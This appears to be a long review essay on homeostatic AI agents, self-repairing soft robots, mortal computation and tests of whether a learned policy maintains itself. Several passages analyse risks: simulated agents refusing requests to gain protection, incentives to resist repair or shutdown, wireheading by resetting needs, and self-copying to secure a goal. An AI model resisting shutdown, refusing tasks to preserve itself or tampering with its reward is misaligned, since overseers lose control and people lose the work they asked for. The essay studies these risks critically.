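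In one population, partners rewarded appeals after polite requests and offers of exchange after transactional ones. In another, they rewarded the opposite pairings. The agents learned opposite habits in the two populations and applied them to unfamiliar questions. Experienced agents lived about 1.5 encounters (5 to 6 per cent) longer than versions that ignored the wording of the request and the identity of the partner.

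The body had a smaller effect on what the agents chose to say. Chen and Chen compared an agent's choices when it had about 50 encounters left with its choices when it had one. Letting the planner see the agent's health increased the difference between the two sets of choices by about 5 percentage points. The damage formula may explain why the effect is so small. Fragility multiplies the damage from answering and the damage from going unprotected by the same factor, so the better choice usually stays the same until the agent is very close to death.

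To isolate the role of lasting damage, Chen and Chen copied 400 experienced agents into different versions of the simulation. In one version, damage accumulated until the agent died. In another, the program restored the agent's health after each encounter. Choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in both, but the benefit carried into the next encounter only in the first, which follows directly from restoring health in the second. The second version also used a different reward, which counted protection and a penalty for each action but ignored health, so the experiment changed the agents' objective as well as whether damage lasted.

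By the grades used here, the agent has a terminal stake in an increasingly fragile body. Damage makes survival harder, but the agent can still perform all four actions and learn just as well when it is nearly dead. Chen and Chen say they haven't realised the stronger case, in which the "policy substrate" (the hardware and stored information that make up the policy) is exposed to open-ended degradation. They also distinguish their agent from a system that produces itself and generates its own norms. Death is final for each simulated life, but the experiment depended on saving the agents and running each one through several possible futures.

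### When self-protection works against people

Chen and Chen's agents refused almost 30 per cent of requests during their adult lives, usually while asking for protection. Refusing often gave them a better chance of survival than complying. This harmed no one in the experiment because the only people affected were simulated. A warehouse robot that bargained with its operators like this would be a nuisance, and a more capable machine might resist people trying to repair it, reassign it or switch it off.

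Whether a homeostatic agent has a reason to resist being switched off depends on its reward. If training treats switching off as the end of an episode, the drive-reduction reward gives an agent at its set point no reason to resist, because being switched off there scores the same as staying there for ever. An agent far from its set point has a reason to delay until it has recovered. A survival bonus, the remedy for agents that learn to die, also gives agents a reason to stay on. So do rewards for useful work, since an agent that is off can't earn them. These incentives affect behaviour only if the policy has learned what the switch does.

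Man and Damasio propose ranking a machine's self-preservation above its particular tasks. This creates a hazard: if the tasks are what people have asked for, the machine will sometimes preserve itself instead of doing them. Man and colleagues discuss this danger at the end of their paper on the digit classifier and suggest empathy as the remedy.

### Coupling the agent to other people's needs

The food-sharing experiments give the suggestion limited support. They show that a self-regulating agent can learn to help another when the other's need counts as its own, and that knowing about the need isn't enough. In the 2024 paper, Yoshida and Man conclude that agents need some motivation beyond their own individual homeostasis. The researchers added that motivation to the drive, with a weight of one half; it didn't emerge from the agent's vulnerability.

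The weight decides how far the help goes. In the row of five squares, each agent's drive is the square of its distance from the set point, and a piece of food supplies 0.1 units of energy. Suppose the agent is short by x and its partner by y, and compare only the immediate rewards. Eating lowers the agent's total drive by 0.2x − 0.01, while passing the food on lowers it by half of 0.2y − 0.01. Passing is therefore better only if

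y > 2x − 0.05

An agent that is short by 0.3 gives the food away only if its partner is short by more than 0.55. Once its own shortage exceeds 0.525, it always does better by eating, because giving would be better only if the partner were short by more than 1, and the partner would already be dead by then. A trained agent also takes later rewards into account, including how letting its partner die would reduce them, so its actual threshold may differ. A designer could raise the weight until the agent put other people first, but the designer would have to decide whom the machine should serve, because homeostasis doesn't determine that.

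A machine coupled to people would also have to know what they needed. The 2025 agents could read each other's signals because the same fixed network generated both agents' signals. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* acknowledges that the method assumes some physiological similarity. Learning what its own low battery looks like would teach a robot very little about reading a human face. Because the robot's reward depends on its estimate of the other's need, it would also be rewarded as much for making a person look content as for making them well. The agents in the experiments could not do the first without the second, because they could affect their partners' expressions only by feeding them.

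Coupling can also give a machine a new reason to resist being switched off. Under the drive-reduction reward, a robot at its own set point loses nothing by being switched off. But if its drive includes another person's hunger, being switched off prevents it from reducing that hunger. It would have a reason to keep running for as long as anyone it was coupled to needed help, even if that person was trying to switch it off. To counter this, the drive would also have to include the person's need for control over the machine, and the experiments include only the need for food.

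### Whether bounded goals are safer

The other proposed remedy relies on homeostatic goals having targets, so that a machine can have enough resources instead of always having a use for more. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that this makes homeostatic agents safer. In his example, an AI that has to make 100 paperclips can stop once it has made them and its other objectives are satisfied, whereas a maximiser would go on making paperclips indefinitely.

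Pihlakas wants such agents to have several objectives, each with a penalty that grows as the square of the distance from its target. This penalizes large errors much more than small ones, so it is hard to justify neglecting one objective to perfect another. He also expects a satisfied agent to have little reason to resist people who change its targets, particularly if its designers allowed for such changes. One difficulty he admits is that the agent may attend only to an objective it can never satisfy, because that objective always stays furthest from its target.

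A commenter on the essay objects that a target for the number of paperclips doesn't limit how hard an agent will work to be sure of hitting it. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can always make it slightly more likely that they stay there, perhaps by building a fortress around the bin. Even a "lazy" agent, one that is penalized for every action, might copy its own program without the laziness and let the copy build the fortress, since this would take the original agent very little work.

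Pihlakas agrees that this could happen, and answers that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. He also argues that the copy would have drawbacks for the agent, because a fortress would use resources that the agent's other objectives need, and the agent would be accountable for what its copy did. The first drawback follows from having several objectives, provided that the fortress does interfere with them. Accountability comes from laws and the people who enforce them, so it isn't an advantage specific to bounded goals.

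A system may also fail to pursue a bounded goal it has been given. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight simulated environments that test for problems such as unlimited consumption of something the agent needs only in moderation. In *BioBlue* (2025), Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave simpler, text-only versions of such tasks to two small language models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The models had to keep one or two quantities near a target for 100 steps, choosing how much to add at each step while random changes pushed the quantities up or down. The instructions explained the objectives, and the models saw the results of all their earlier choices.

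Both models usually managed one quantity well. With two, they often started well and then began to increase one of them without limit. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini finished almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. On the second-to-last step it added 325 more units, for which it received 325 points and a penalty of about 110,000. It would have scored far better by adding nothing, so it wasn't exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

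Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency of language models to continue their own earlier patterns. This run fits that explanation, since for long stretches the model added 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on, as if counting in fives. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a clearly stated target will hold an AI system back. It is weak evidence about agents trained on homeostatic rewards, since nobody had trained these models on the task, and both models are far behind current systems.

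Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested trained agents in a small grid world where they had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal quickly. They also had three needs, which they could relieve by seeing new views, picking up the key and opening the door. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive, which was the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. By the same algebra as in the equivalence proof, no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode.

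Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of wireheading, in which an agent satisfies its reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. Agents learned the task in only 2 of the 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a different arrangement of rooms and a ball to collect, none of the 20 runs with the action succeeded, compared with all 20 without it.

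The cap on the reward didn't prevent this, even though giving up the task was a bad strategy. The best policies used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal, earning at least 1.46 in total on every layout Metoyer checked, while the trained agents earned about 0.7. The agents didn't press the reset obsessively. It made up 6 to 27 per cent of their actions in the four settings of the main task, and random choice among the seven actions would have given 14 per cent. Metoyer concludes that the agents failed to learn the task and went on acting almost at random.

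Part of the reason may be that a reset removes the rewards that would have guided the agent towards the goal. Picking up the key at the start relieves a need of about 0.5 and earns a reward of at least 0.25. Needs grow by 1/160 per step, so picking up the key twenty steps after a reset earns only about 0.016. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one comparison agents with no needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs, while those with resettable needs did so in 1 of 20. All 20 runs succeeded when each use of the reset carried a penalty of 0.1, but only 3 did when the penalty was 0.01.

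These results count against the idea that a bounded reward isn't worth tampering with. They count less against Pihlakas's claim about extreme behaviour, since the agents wandered around a small room with their needs satisfied and had nothing to gain from drastic action. A household robot that did the same would do no useful work, but it probably wouldn't be dangerous.

A functional stake wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from tampering. The needs in Metoyer's work affected only the reward, so resetting them didn't harm the agent's body. If the warehouse robot could freeze its battery gauge at 80 per cent, its wheels would still slow down as the real charge fell. But the robot would already have received all the reward it could from a drive-reduction reward calculated from the gauge, and the slower wheels wouldn't reduce that reward. Training would teach the robot to protect its battery only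 if the robot were also rewarded for something it needed the battery to do.

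## Giving the agent a body that can be damaged

An agent in the food-sharing field stops moving when its energy runs low because a programmer wrote that rule, and the programmer could delete it. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed letting the robot's own material impose such consequences. For example, a cut in a soft limb weakens it regardless of the robot's program.

### A soft body full of sensors

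Man and Damasio proposed making robots from soft materials with sensors throughout to detect pressure, stretching and damage. A robot would also learn to associate these signals with what it sees and hears. If it had scraped itself on a rough wall, it could then treat the sight of another rough wall as a warning.

Man and Damasio deliberately give their robot a body that is easy to damage. Engineers usually make a robot resilient by adding armour or processing power, but Man and Damasio write that they begin by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability" (quoted in Harrison, Rorot and Laukaityte, *Mind the matter*, 2022). Their robot has to keep its body within a narrow range of conditions to go on working, which gives it something to regulate.

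Soft parts suit this plan because they tend to wear out gradually. A robot that detects a limb weakening has time to move differently, as adaptivity requires, whereas a part that works normally until it snaps gives no warning. Soft parts also wear out quickly. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum et al., 2026) puts the continuous working life of many soft actuators at hours or even minutes, while brushless electric motors can last orders of magnitude longer. The paper describes poor reliability as a major obstacle to using soft robots outside the laboratory.

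Rigid robots are vulnerable too. The heat-aware walking robot's motors stop working properly when they overheat, and sensors can measure the heat long before that happens. A rigid machine with good sensors for strain, heat and wear would have much of what Man and Damasio wanted, so a soft body looks more like a convenient way to make a robot vulnerable than a necessary one.

### Cutting, burning and gluing a soft wrist

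Some soft materials can heal themselves when damaged. *Bioinspired soft robotics* (2023), a review, describes sensors, actuators and manipulators that work again after healing. It lists the efficiency of healing, its lasting effects and the lack of theories for predicting it as topics for further work.

Avtges and colleagues instead leave the material damaged and have the software adapt. Their robot wrist contains six hollow plastic cylinders with lattice walls, each of which lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. A camera inside the wrist tracks how far the end plate has moved, and a neural network uses this to estimate the forces on the wrist. Cutting a strut in a cylinder's lattice makes the cylinder less stiff, so the estimates become less accurate.

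The researchers listed 54 ways of damaging a cylinder, either by cutting a strut or by melting neighbouring struts together. They recorded about six hours of data from intact and damaged cylinders and used it to train a network that predicts forces for a given state of damage. When new damage occurs, the program keeps the network fixed, takes its predictions for 30 representative kinds of damage, and finds the weighted mixture that best fits new measurements. This takes 37 seconds for one cylinder, including 30 seconds of data collection, and it reduced the sensing error by 87 per cent on average.

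In another test, a robot arm had to slide the wrist along a curved surface, guided only by the forces the wrist sensed. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder, cut another and let the program adapt, the wrist again stayed in contact for 85 per cent of the path, averaged over three trials. Without adaptation, the damaged wrist soon lost contact and did not finish the path.

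This is good evidence that a soft machine can quickly learn how damage has affected it. To do so, however, the program had to compare its estimates with correct forces from an outside sensor, though a known weight would also work. The method uses no reinforcement learning. The wrist served only as a sensor in the tracing test, so it could not act to avoid damage, and people repaired it.

The method also doesn't distinguish repair from damage. One cylinder had a stiffness of 0.36 newtons per millimetre when new, 0.30 after a cut and 0.39 after the researchers glued it. Another went from 0.34 to 0.29 and then to 0.30. Avtges and colleagues therefore treat a repair as one more change to adapt to. The program's only criterion is the accuracy of its force estimates, and they found that breaking part of the lattice can improve it, perhaps because the cylinder then behaves more like a simple spring.

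To make the wrist homeostatic, a designer would have to add a drive, such as one that grows with the number of broken struts, and let the wrist act to reduce it. The methods for this seem to be available, since Avtges, Ketchum and several of the same colleagues had already used reinforcement learning on a soft robot for dynamic tasks in 2025.

### Machines that find their own energy

Energy is a simpler need than an intact body. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) likens a low battery to hunger and hot motors to feeling too hot, and cites the Roomba, a robot vacuum that drives back to its charger, as a machine that already restores its own homeostasis. The Roomba has a functional stake in its charge, but it depends on a household that pays for the electricity and will carry the robot to the charger if it gets stuck.

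The EcoBots, a series of robots from Bristol, come closer to feeding themselves. They run on microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria generate electricity as they break down organic matter such as dead flies. If the bacteria go without food for long enough, they die, so starvation damages the power supply as well as draining it. Engineers designed the robots' behaviour directly instead of training it with rewards.

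*Glamour muscles* (2023) objects that the machines in much of this work only passively undergo the forces acting on them. Researchers have built robots that can be injured, that fall apart or that are made of living tissue, but these robots generally don't resist disorder or secure the conditions they need to keep operating. Some can rearrange what is left of their bodies after an injury, but they cannot grow new structures.

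| Machine | What can physically go wrong | How it responds | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft wrist | Someone cuts or melts its struts | Corrects its force estimates | How stiffness changes with damage |
| Heat-aware walking robot | Its motors overheat | Walks in a way that limits the heat | A policy, by reinforcement learning |
| Roomba | Its battery runs down | Returns to its charger | Nothing, as far as charging is concerned |
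| EcoBots | Their bacteria starve | Use food to keep the fuel cells running | Nothing |

Of the systems in the table, only the walking robot uses a policy learned from reward to act on a measured condition of its body. Its body is rigid, and the heat limit is there to help it walk. The wrist has a soft body that can be damaged, but no policy for looking after it.

### Building from active matter

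Harrison and colleagues think soft parts aren't enough and that a robot should also be precarious, lasting only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, as a cell does. The soft wrist isn't precarious in this sense, because it would stay intact if left unused in a drawer for a month.

They propose building robots from active matter, materials made of many small units that each convert energy into movement, as the motor proteins in a cell do. They contrast this with a thin layer of oil in an evenly heated pan. The oil forms a regular pattern of hexagons that lasts only while the heat is on, so the pattern depends on a continuing process. But the oil molecules are passive, and heat from the stove drives their movement.

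A self-propelled oil droplet meets their definition. Convection currents inside the droplet push it along, and this movement brings it to the chemicals that keep the currents going. The droplet's behaviour therefore helps sustain the process that produces it, unlike the behaviour of the wrist or the Roomba. However, the droplet has no learned policy to preserve, and it exists because an experimenter set up suitable conditions.

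The most elaborate example in *Mind the matter* is the xenobot, a small cluster of living frog cells. Its designers search for useful body shapes in simulation by comparing them on simple tasks, then finish the real tissue by hand. Xenobots forage around a dish and gather any loose stem cells they are given into new clusters with similar abilities. Harrison and colleagues call this an initial hint that their approach could work. They admit that current systems can't organise themselves from the molecular scale upwards, so researchers have to guide the process painstakingly. They also think it will probably take longer than the lifetimes of today's AI researchers to make robots of this kind that can drive cars or perform surgery.

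Harrison and colleagues would train such robots less by reward than by arranging risks and opportunities for them, somewhat as parents do for a child. The robots would discover for themselves what was good for them. But the researcher would remain largely in control, they say, steering the robots towards states the researcher considers useful. Even if designers can't write a reward function for active matter, they can still decide which of its forms survive.

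### From a mortal body to care for others

Damasio returned to the subject with a larger group in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani et al., 2025). They argue that vulnerable bodies would make artificial agents better at coping with unfamiliar situations and could lead them to care for others.

They start from two conditions, which they name after phrases from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means the agent's sensors, policy and motors are part of its environment, so events there can change how these parts work. "Being-towards-death" means the agent drifts towards terminal states, from which it can't recover, unless it acts to prevent this.

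They argue that an agent in this position does best over the long run by keeping its options open. They measure this by empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions influence its future states. Empowerment is zero in a terminal state because every action there leads to the same result. Keeping options open for a long time requires a good understanding of cause and effect, including how the agent's own body works. This understanding should carry over to new situations better than responses learned for a single task. Other agents also affect which options remain. If an agent's future depends on their staying healthy and reliable, it has a reason to help them and may come to treat them as extensions of itself.

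An agent whose body can be damaged could plausibly learn to generalise, because it needs a good model of the world to survive. But it might die before it acquires one, or survive by staying in the part of its environment it already understands.

Whether such an agent comes to care about others depends on how much it needs them. Christov-Moore and colleagues present cooperation as an advantage where agents are sufficiently interdependent, but one of their proposed uses is looking after old people. The patients who need the most care are the least able to preserve a robot's options, and someone who is bedridden can do very little.

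They also expect mortal agents to be cautious about actions that can't be undone. They point out that unscrewing the lid of a glass jar is easy to reverse, unlike smashing the jar. An agent that protects its own options has reason not to smash a jar it might need. Whether it will spare somebody else's jar depends, again, on whether its own future is tied to that person's.

Christov-Moore and colleagues propose simulations but don't run them. An agent's vision might grow coarser as its energy fell, its joints might stop working after damage, or an injury might alter the weights of its policy. The article's evidence comes from other groups' experiments, including the one in which agents shared food only if the researchers had added the partner's need to the agents' own drive. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this result as support for extending the self to include others. It also counts against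 the idea that shared vulnerability produces care, because the agents that let their partners starve were just as vulnerable as the ones that shared.

Another experiment used agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states, with no reward for survival. They went straight to food when their energy was low and explored at other times. One agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that a "pet" could move around more, and Christov-Moore and colleagues stress that it had no explicit objective concerning others. But this happened when the agent's representation of the world included the pet's states, so a roaming pet directly increased the variety the agent was maximising.

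The article acknowledges that a self-preserving agent might resist being switched off, but argues that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous. It also argues that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. None of the experiments it cites tests these claims.

### Replacing the body and copying the policy

Suppose the warehouse robot now has a soft body full of sensors, and a forklift crushes it. The company buys another body, loads the saved weights into it, and has the robot sweeping again that afternoon. The accident destroyed the body but didn't damage the policy. Making the body softer or more sensitive wouldn't change this, because the weights are numbers in digital memory and a copy of them works as well as the original.

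Damage to a body therefore gives an agent at most a functional stake, as long as someone can copy the policy out of it. Christov-Moore and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining death from the agent's point of view, as a state from which it can't continue according to its own model of the world. They allow that outsiders might restore parts of the system. A robot that didn't know it had a backup could be as careful as one without a backup, but its caution would come from a mistaken belief, and its policy would still survive the crash.

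A policy shaped by one body may fit another poorly, and the soft wrist gives some idea of how large this effect can be. When Avtges and colleagues used settings fitted to one state of the wrist on another, the force errors were about twice as large as with freshly fitted settings. But collecting the data for a new fit took a minute, and the computation took 4.5 seconds on a laptop, so the settings that account for the wrist's damage are specific to one body but very quick to replace.

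### Mortal computation

Ordinary processors of a given type all carry out the same instructions, so a trained network's weights work equally well on any of them. In 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described hardware whose components differ from one unit to the next in ways nobody has measured. If a network learns on such a chip, its weights come to compensate for that chip's irregularities, so they are of little use on any other. In a passage that Kleiner quotes in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Hinton calls such a computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware".

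In the earlier example of a constitutive stake, the robot's weights were unique only because nobody had copied them. Mortal computation would make them unique for a physical reason.

The main motive for mortal computation is to save energy. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) notes that moving data between a computer's memory and its processor can take nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic itself. A chip that computes with the same components that store its weights avoids most of that data movement. Hinton thought this might be the only way to run a trillion-parameter network on a few watts, according to a passage quoted in *Physical Foundation Models* (2026). This approach would require a learning procedure that works efficiently in hardware whose exact details are unknown.

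Ororbia and Friston concede that giving up copying looks like a disadvantage and that the resulting programs could be brittle. A company with a thousand robots would have to train a thousand policies, and it couldn't back any of them up or restore an earlier version after a mistake. It would also lose the resets that most homeostatic training relies on. The simulated forager needed up to 87 days of experience spread over many bodies. A mortal policy would need all of that experience in one machine, and if the machine's soft actuators lasted ten hours each, someone would have to replace each one about 200 times.

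The hardware is still at an early stage. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of transistors that adjust themselves. The circuit settles under its input voltages, then the experimenter nudges the outputs towards the right answer and lets it settle again. Each transistor changes its own setting according to how the voltages around it differ between the two states, so no central processor has to work out the changes.

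The largest such circuit built in hardware has 32 transistors and has learned only small demonstration tasks. In simulation, Pandey and colleagues trained a network of 1,247 transistors that recognised 353 of 360 handwritten digits, and one of 13,664 that produced grammatical sentences from a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols. Digit networks trained with random defects in the simulated transistors and noise in the measurements still scored 96.9 per cent. These larger networks are simulated on a digital computer, so for now anyone can copy them.

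Energy savings are also hardest to get during learning. *Analog Alchemy* (2024) reports that chips storing their weights in memristive components, which hold information as electrical resistance, had not matched the efficiency of digital accelerators for learning. The components could store each weight only coarsely, so a separate processor had to add up the small corrections, which used a lot of energy. That processor also holds part of what the system is learning in ordinary, copyable form.

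Even with a mature version of mortal computation, a policy could largely survive the loss of its chip. While the first chip still worked, an engineer could record its outputs for many inputs and train a second chip to imitate them. The second chip's weights would be different, but the robot would behave in much the same way. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know. On the second, it goes beyond some of the constraints of ordinary computation. If the first reading is right, better measurement would be enough to make the policy copyable again.

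A controller can be inseparable from its body without being unique. *Embodying mechano-fluidic memory in soft machines to program behaviors upon interactions* (2025) describes a soft crawler that needs no electronics or software for control, because its memory is a flexible shell that can rest in either of two shapes. Tearing the shell would destroy the memory, but a manufacturer could presumably mould another that works the same way.

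The other limitation is that mortality doesn't make a policy responsible for its own survival. A mortal chip in a data centre would depend on technicians for its power and cooling. For the stake to be constitutive, the chip would have to be part of something like the warehouse robot and depend on the robot's behaviour for its power and protection.

Drift, a defect of analog hardware, might bring a robot closer to having something at stake. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez et al., 2026) notes that weights stored in analog hardware may change over time, in addition to needing training on each device. Engineers would like to eliminate this drift because a policy that nobody corrects will gradually stop working. But if the robot kept learning as it worked, and this practice corrected the drift, the policy would last only as long as the robot kept using it.

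## Testing whether a policy maintains itself

Five kinds of interference are useful for testing whether a robot's policy lasts only because the robot keeps using it: reversing the objective, switching off the reward, removing the resets, blocking the behaviour and disturbing it. An ordinary homeostatic agent does badly on most of these tests. Some older, simpler models built without any reward do better.

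### Reversing the objective

An experimenter runs this check by flipping the sign of the drive-reduction reward, so that the agent earns reward when its drive rises, and training the same learner for the same number of steps. The learner fails if it becomes as good at leaving the set point as it was at staying there, because nothing about it favoured staying. It passes if the reversed version does markedly worse because leaving the set point damages its ability to learn.

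The simulated animal that forages for red and blue food would almost certainly fail this test. With the reward reversed, it would earn a positive reward for every ball it ate above its set point, and about ten balls of one colour would take it from the set point to the fatal bound. Starving takes about 6,700 steps, so overeating is usually the faster way to raise the drive. The animal would probably learn to walk to food much as it did with the original reward, and then eat until it died. Training would continue after each death, because the program would put the same network into a new body.

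A functional stake doesn't guarantee a pass either. A reversed learner would do very well in the food-sharing field, where agents that become too hungry to move can't recover by eating. The damage must affect the learning process, as it does in the imaginary warehouse robot whose computer suspends learning below 20 per cent charge, and no reset may undo it.

Some tasks are also easier in one direction than the other. Letting a pole fall over is easier than balancing it, whether or not the learner has anything at stake. The experimenter therefore needs to repeat both training runs with the side effects of deviation removed. If the gap between the original and the reversed learner closes, the side effects caused it and the learner passes.

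### Switching off the reward and the resets

An informative test of whether a policy maintains itself sets the reward to zero but leaves learning switched on. If the weights were frozen, any policy would remain unchanged without its reward function, including a chess program's. The system passes if its behaviour continues because performing that behaviour supplies what the learning mechanism needs to preserve it.

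Without reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would unlearn the behaviour. Take an agent that stores an estimated value for each action and, after each try, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards a new value calculated from the result. Suppose its favourite action always leads back to the same situation. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward, the new value is 0.9 times the current estimate, so each update cuts the estimate by 1 per cent. After 100 updates, the estimate has fallen to 37 per cent of its original value. Once it reaches the level of the alternatives, the agent no longer prefers that action. Methods that adjust the policy directly, like the one that trained the foraging animal, may lose the behaviour more slowly, but without reward they can't correct random drift.

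Without resets, the system has to learn and act in one continuous run, and failure is final. It passes the test if it keeps itself going throughout and if failure would destroy what it had learned. Agents that cannot die meet only the first condition. The foraging animal would fail even that one, because the ten animals that gather experience for one network could all starve before training changed any weights. A fully trained animal might live indefinitely in a well-stocked field, but it would still fail the second condition, because its policy would remain if it died.

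A method can depend on resets even when it looks self-contained. In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, Braccini, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2024) simulate robots controlled by networks of 100 nodes, each either on or off. Three of the nodes are "essential". The robot first runs without an environment, and the average activity of its essential nodes during that run becomes its ideal state. In an unfamiliar environment, it then tries different connections between its outputs and its surroundings, and keeps a change only if the essential nodes end up no further from the ideal.

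The ideal values here come from the network's own undisturbed activity, which is an advantage over the warehouse robot's 80 per cent, although the designers still decide which nodes count. But every rewired version starts from the same initial conditions and has the same lifespan. Braccini and colleagues have in mind emergency work after earthquakes and fires, where a robot can't restore those conditions after each failed attempt.

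### Blocking the behaviour and disturbing it

In the blocking check, the experimenter prevents a system from performing its behaviour for some time, while supplying power and anything else it needs, and leaves an identical copy free to act. A system passes only if the mechanism that produces its behaviour decays in the blocked copy but not in the free one. A standard homeostatic agent fails because its weights would be the same after a year on a disk.

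A system passes the disturbance check if it restores its old pattern after a disruption, even though another pattern would score as well. Suppose the warehouse robot always passes a certain shelf on the left on its way to the dock, although the right side is equally short. Someone closes the left side for a day, the robot learns to use the right, and then the left side reopens. A robot that maintains its route would return to the left, but one that regulates only its battery has no reason to, because both routes earn the same reward. The Boolean robots fail because they accept any wiring that brings their essential nodes close enough to the ideal, regardless of the behavior it produces.

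A pendulum clock passes the disturbance check because it returns to its rhythm after a nudge, but its gears would be unchanged if someone held the pendulum still for a month. Restoring a pattern is therefore weak evidence of self-maintenance unless the mechanism also decays when the behaviour stops.

### Neurons that rewire themselves when their activity leaves its bounds

Ashby's homeostat changed its own connections whenever a current crossed a threshold. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) applied the same principle to the individual neurons of a simulated light-seeking robot. A neuron's incoming connections stay fixed while its activity is within set bounds. If the neuron becomes too active or too quiet, the connections change until its activity is back within bounds.

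The robots received no reward during their lives. An evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of robots and breeds varied copies of the better ones, selected robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons within bounds. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors, a change they had never encountered during evolution. At first they could no longer approach lights. In most cases this pushed neurons out of bounds and triggered changes in the connections. After a long period of poor performance, the robots began approaching lights again. They also eventually adapted to large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

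The robot has no signal for missing the light, only neurons that are in or out of bounds, so light-seeking returns only if it happens to coincide with the neurons staying within bounds. Iizuka and Di Paolo (2008), in *Extended Homeostatic Adaptation*, identify this as the model's weakness. Evolution sometimes produced robots whose neurons stayed within bounds even after the robot had lost the light. Nothing then makes the robot change, so it can wander away from the light forever.

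They tried to repair the model by tying failure to instability as well as success to stability. In their version, a connection changes at the rate

η × (1 − sender's activity) × p

where η is a rate that evolution sets for each connection. The factor p is zero while the receiving neuron's activity is above a threshold, and rises towards 1 as its activity falls to zero. They also gave the neurons a strong negative resting level. With no input at all, a neuron's activity settles at 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is low enough to keep its connections changing unless evolution makes the threshold tiny. Half of the evolutionary trials took place in the dark, where robots scored points for having neurons out of bounds. Finally, the strength of each connection followed the sine of its stored weight, so that a weight that kept growing would make the connection alternately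 stronger and weaker instead of sticking at its maximum.

Iizuka and Di Paolo ran evolution ten times for each of three versions of the model, with random connections at the start of every trial. They then swapped the sensors of the best robots and counted a robot as recovered if it approached ten lights in a row by the time the 300th light appeared. Robots with all the changes were very likely to recover, and more likely than those without the resting level. In one run, the sensors were swapped at the 13th light and swapped back at the 30th, and the robot adapted both times. Robots in the original model had not adapted to the second swap.

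The connections settled at very different values each time a robot started afresh, so the robot restores light-seeking but not the particular wiring that produced it before. On the disturbance check, it falls between a system that restores only a score and one that restores a pattern in detail.

Darkness is a natural version of the blocking check. In the dark, a robot from the 2008 model can't seek light, its neurons go quiet, and the rule keeps changing its connections. The wiring that produced light-seeking should therefore decay from disuse. This follows from the rule and from the selection for instability in the dark, but Iizuka and Di Paolo don't report keeping an adapted robot in darkness and measuring what it lost. If a light came back, the robot could presumably build new wiring, as it does from a random start, because the rule and evolved rates it needs to do so don't decay.

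In his lecture slides on Ashby, Di Paolo asks how a variable can be essential if it can leave its bounds without causing death. The question applies to his own robot, because a neuron that goes quiet isn't dying. The bounds matter only because crossing them starts the rewiring. But this rewiring gives the robot more than a scored stake, since deviation changes how it acts whether or not anyone scores it.

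In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) present an earlier model with two sets of bounds, and they used evolution to link each set to approaching a different light. The resulting robot kept to one light for a while and later switched to the other, which they interpret as a minimal form of preference. The robot had no instruction about which light to favour at a given time, but Iizuka and Di Paolo had supplied both options, and they describe the position of the bounds as arbitrary except for considerations of symmetry.

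### A habit that lasts because the robot repeats it

The model in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) uses neither reward nor bounds. Egbert and Barandiaran compare it to a footpath across a field, where people wear down the grass by walking on it and the worn grass makes the next person more likely to go the same way.

The robot's controller records its history as a collection of nodes. Each node stores the readings of all the robot's sensors and motors at one moment, how those readings were changing, and a weight, which starts at zero. When the robot comes close to a recorded state again, the nearby nodes make its motors change as they did before. They also pull the robot towards states it already knows. In simplified form, the rule for the motors is

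change in motors = Σ influence × (recorded change + pull) / Σ influence

where Σ means adding up over all the nodes, and a node's influence is its closeness to the present state multiplied by 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025 × weight)). Closeness is 1 at the node itself and practically zero a tenth of the full sensor or motor range away. The weight changes at the rate

change in weight = −1 + 10 × closeness

A node that the robot never revisits loses one unit of weight per unit of time. Its influence halves after about 440 time units and falls to a tenth after about 1,180. While the robot is exactly at the node, the weight grows by 9 units per unit of time, so a node can keep its weight if the robot spends a tenth of its time there. The controller adds new nodes where the total influence of the existing ones is below 1.

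In the simplest experiment, a robot with one motor and one light sensor moved along a line. For 20 time units, an outside program drove it back and forth on one side of a light. The habit controller then took over and kept up almost the same movement. At time 35, Egbert and Barandiaran put the robot back at its starting point, and it soon returned to moving back and forth at the same distance from the light, with the same amplitude and frequency. The model has no score that this movement could raise, so the robot was restoring the pattern itself. But the run was too short to show that repetition maintained the habit, because even a node the robot never revisited would have lost less than 5 per cent of its influence by time 35.

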